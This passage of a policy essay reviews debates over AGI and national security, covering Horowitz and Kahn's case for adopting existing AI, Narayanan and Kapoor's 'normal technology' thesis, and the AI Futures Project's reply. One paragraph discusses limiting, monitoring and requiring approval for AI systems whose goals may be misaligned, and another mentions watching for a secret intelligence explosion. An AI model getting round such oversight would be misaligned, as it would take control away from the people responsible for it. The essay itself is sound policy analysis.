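Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had introduced the 2020 roundtable that ranked superintelligence below more immediate risks, renewed their case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). They doubted that AGI was as near as AI companies suggested, but their main complaint was that pursuing it displaces efforts to use existing AI. They argued that countries gain power from a technology by using it widely, and that China was concentrating on putting existing AI to work while Americans talked about a race to superintelligence. In their view, the United States could therefore build the best models and still fall behind.

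*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a fuller theory. Their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They separate four stages: new methods, products built on those methods, people's decisions to use the products, and the reorganisation of work around them. The first stage can move very fast, while the last takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories.

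Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They describe a hospital program meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. After such failures, hospitals and regulators insist on more testing, and the same should apply to weapons.

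Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether intelligence brings power by itself. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools and can use AI to check AI. People can also limit what a system may access, monitor it and require approval for important actions, even if its goals are not perfectly aligned with theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that work against many kinds of failure, over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They think such attempts would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

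Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because people start using it at work without waiting for their employer's permission, and that it could speed up AI research inside a few laboratories before the rest of the economy had reorganised. The Pentagon's rush to give its staff access to commercial models lends some support to the first point. But having access doesn't mean staff are doing useful work with the models, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the reorganisation to take much longer.

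The second point matters more for security. Slow diffusion is good evidence against sudden economic upheaval but much weaker evidence against sudden danger, because the four stages describe how a society benefits from a technology. A hostile government needs only one capable team to break into a power grid. It does not need a regulator's approval, and its victim does not have to adopt the technology. Mitre's million programmers could start work as soon as the company had enough chips.

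The two camps later agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor did not concede that such an explosion was likely, but a government that followed the joint advice would have to keep AGI on its agenda.

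### Which premises have changed

Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS primer of 2018, still holds that the armed forces gain or lose most by how well they use the AI they have, and that unreliable systems are a danger in themselves. In 2018 he was explaining why a chess program could not run an army, and he used general AI mainly as a contrast. By 2025 powerful people wanted to fund general AI, and he argued against the cost of pursuing it. He doesn't object to research on the subject, since he directs Perry World House, which commissioned papers with RAND on the AGI race.

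The old forecast that AGI was "decades" away is now much less convincing, and so is the belief that general AI would need its own science, separate from the methods that were already working. JASON had classed AGI as a small and slow branch of the field, but Congress now lists frontier models and agents among the technologies that might lead to it.

The White House subcommittee's argument that the right policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified also has fewer defenders now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful models would do harm if AI is a normal technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI will not be a normal technology, and so recommends keeping such models away from terrorists and hostile states. Both sides accept that the right policy depends on how dangerous AI will be.

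The argument about adoption does not depend on when AGI arrives. If a company announced AGI next month, a supply officer would still have to find out whether it could read maintenance reports, and commanders would still have to learn when to overrule it. Horowitz and Kahn are right that a country can neglect this work while it focuses on reaching AGI. That is a reason to adopt existing AI well, but it is a reason to leave AGI out of security policy only if attention to AGI takes money or people away from adoption. A Manhattan Project would do so, while a committee of senior officers that meets four times a year would take very little of either by comparison.
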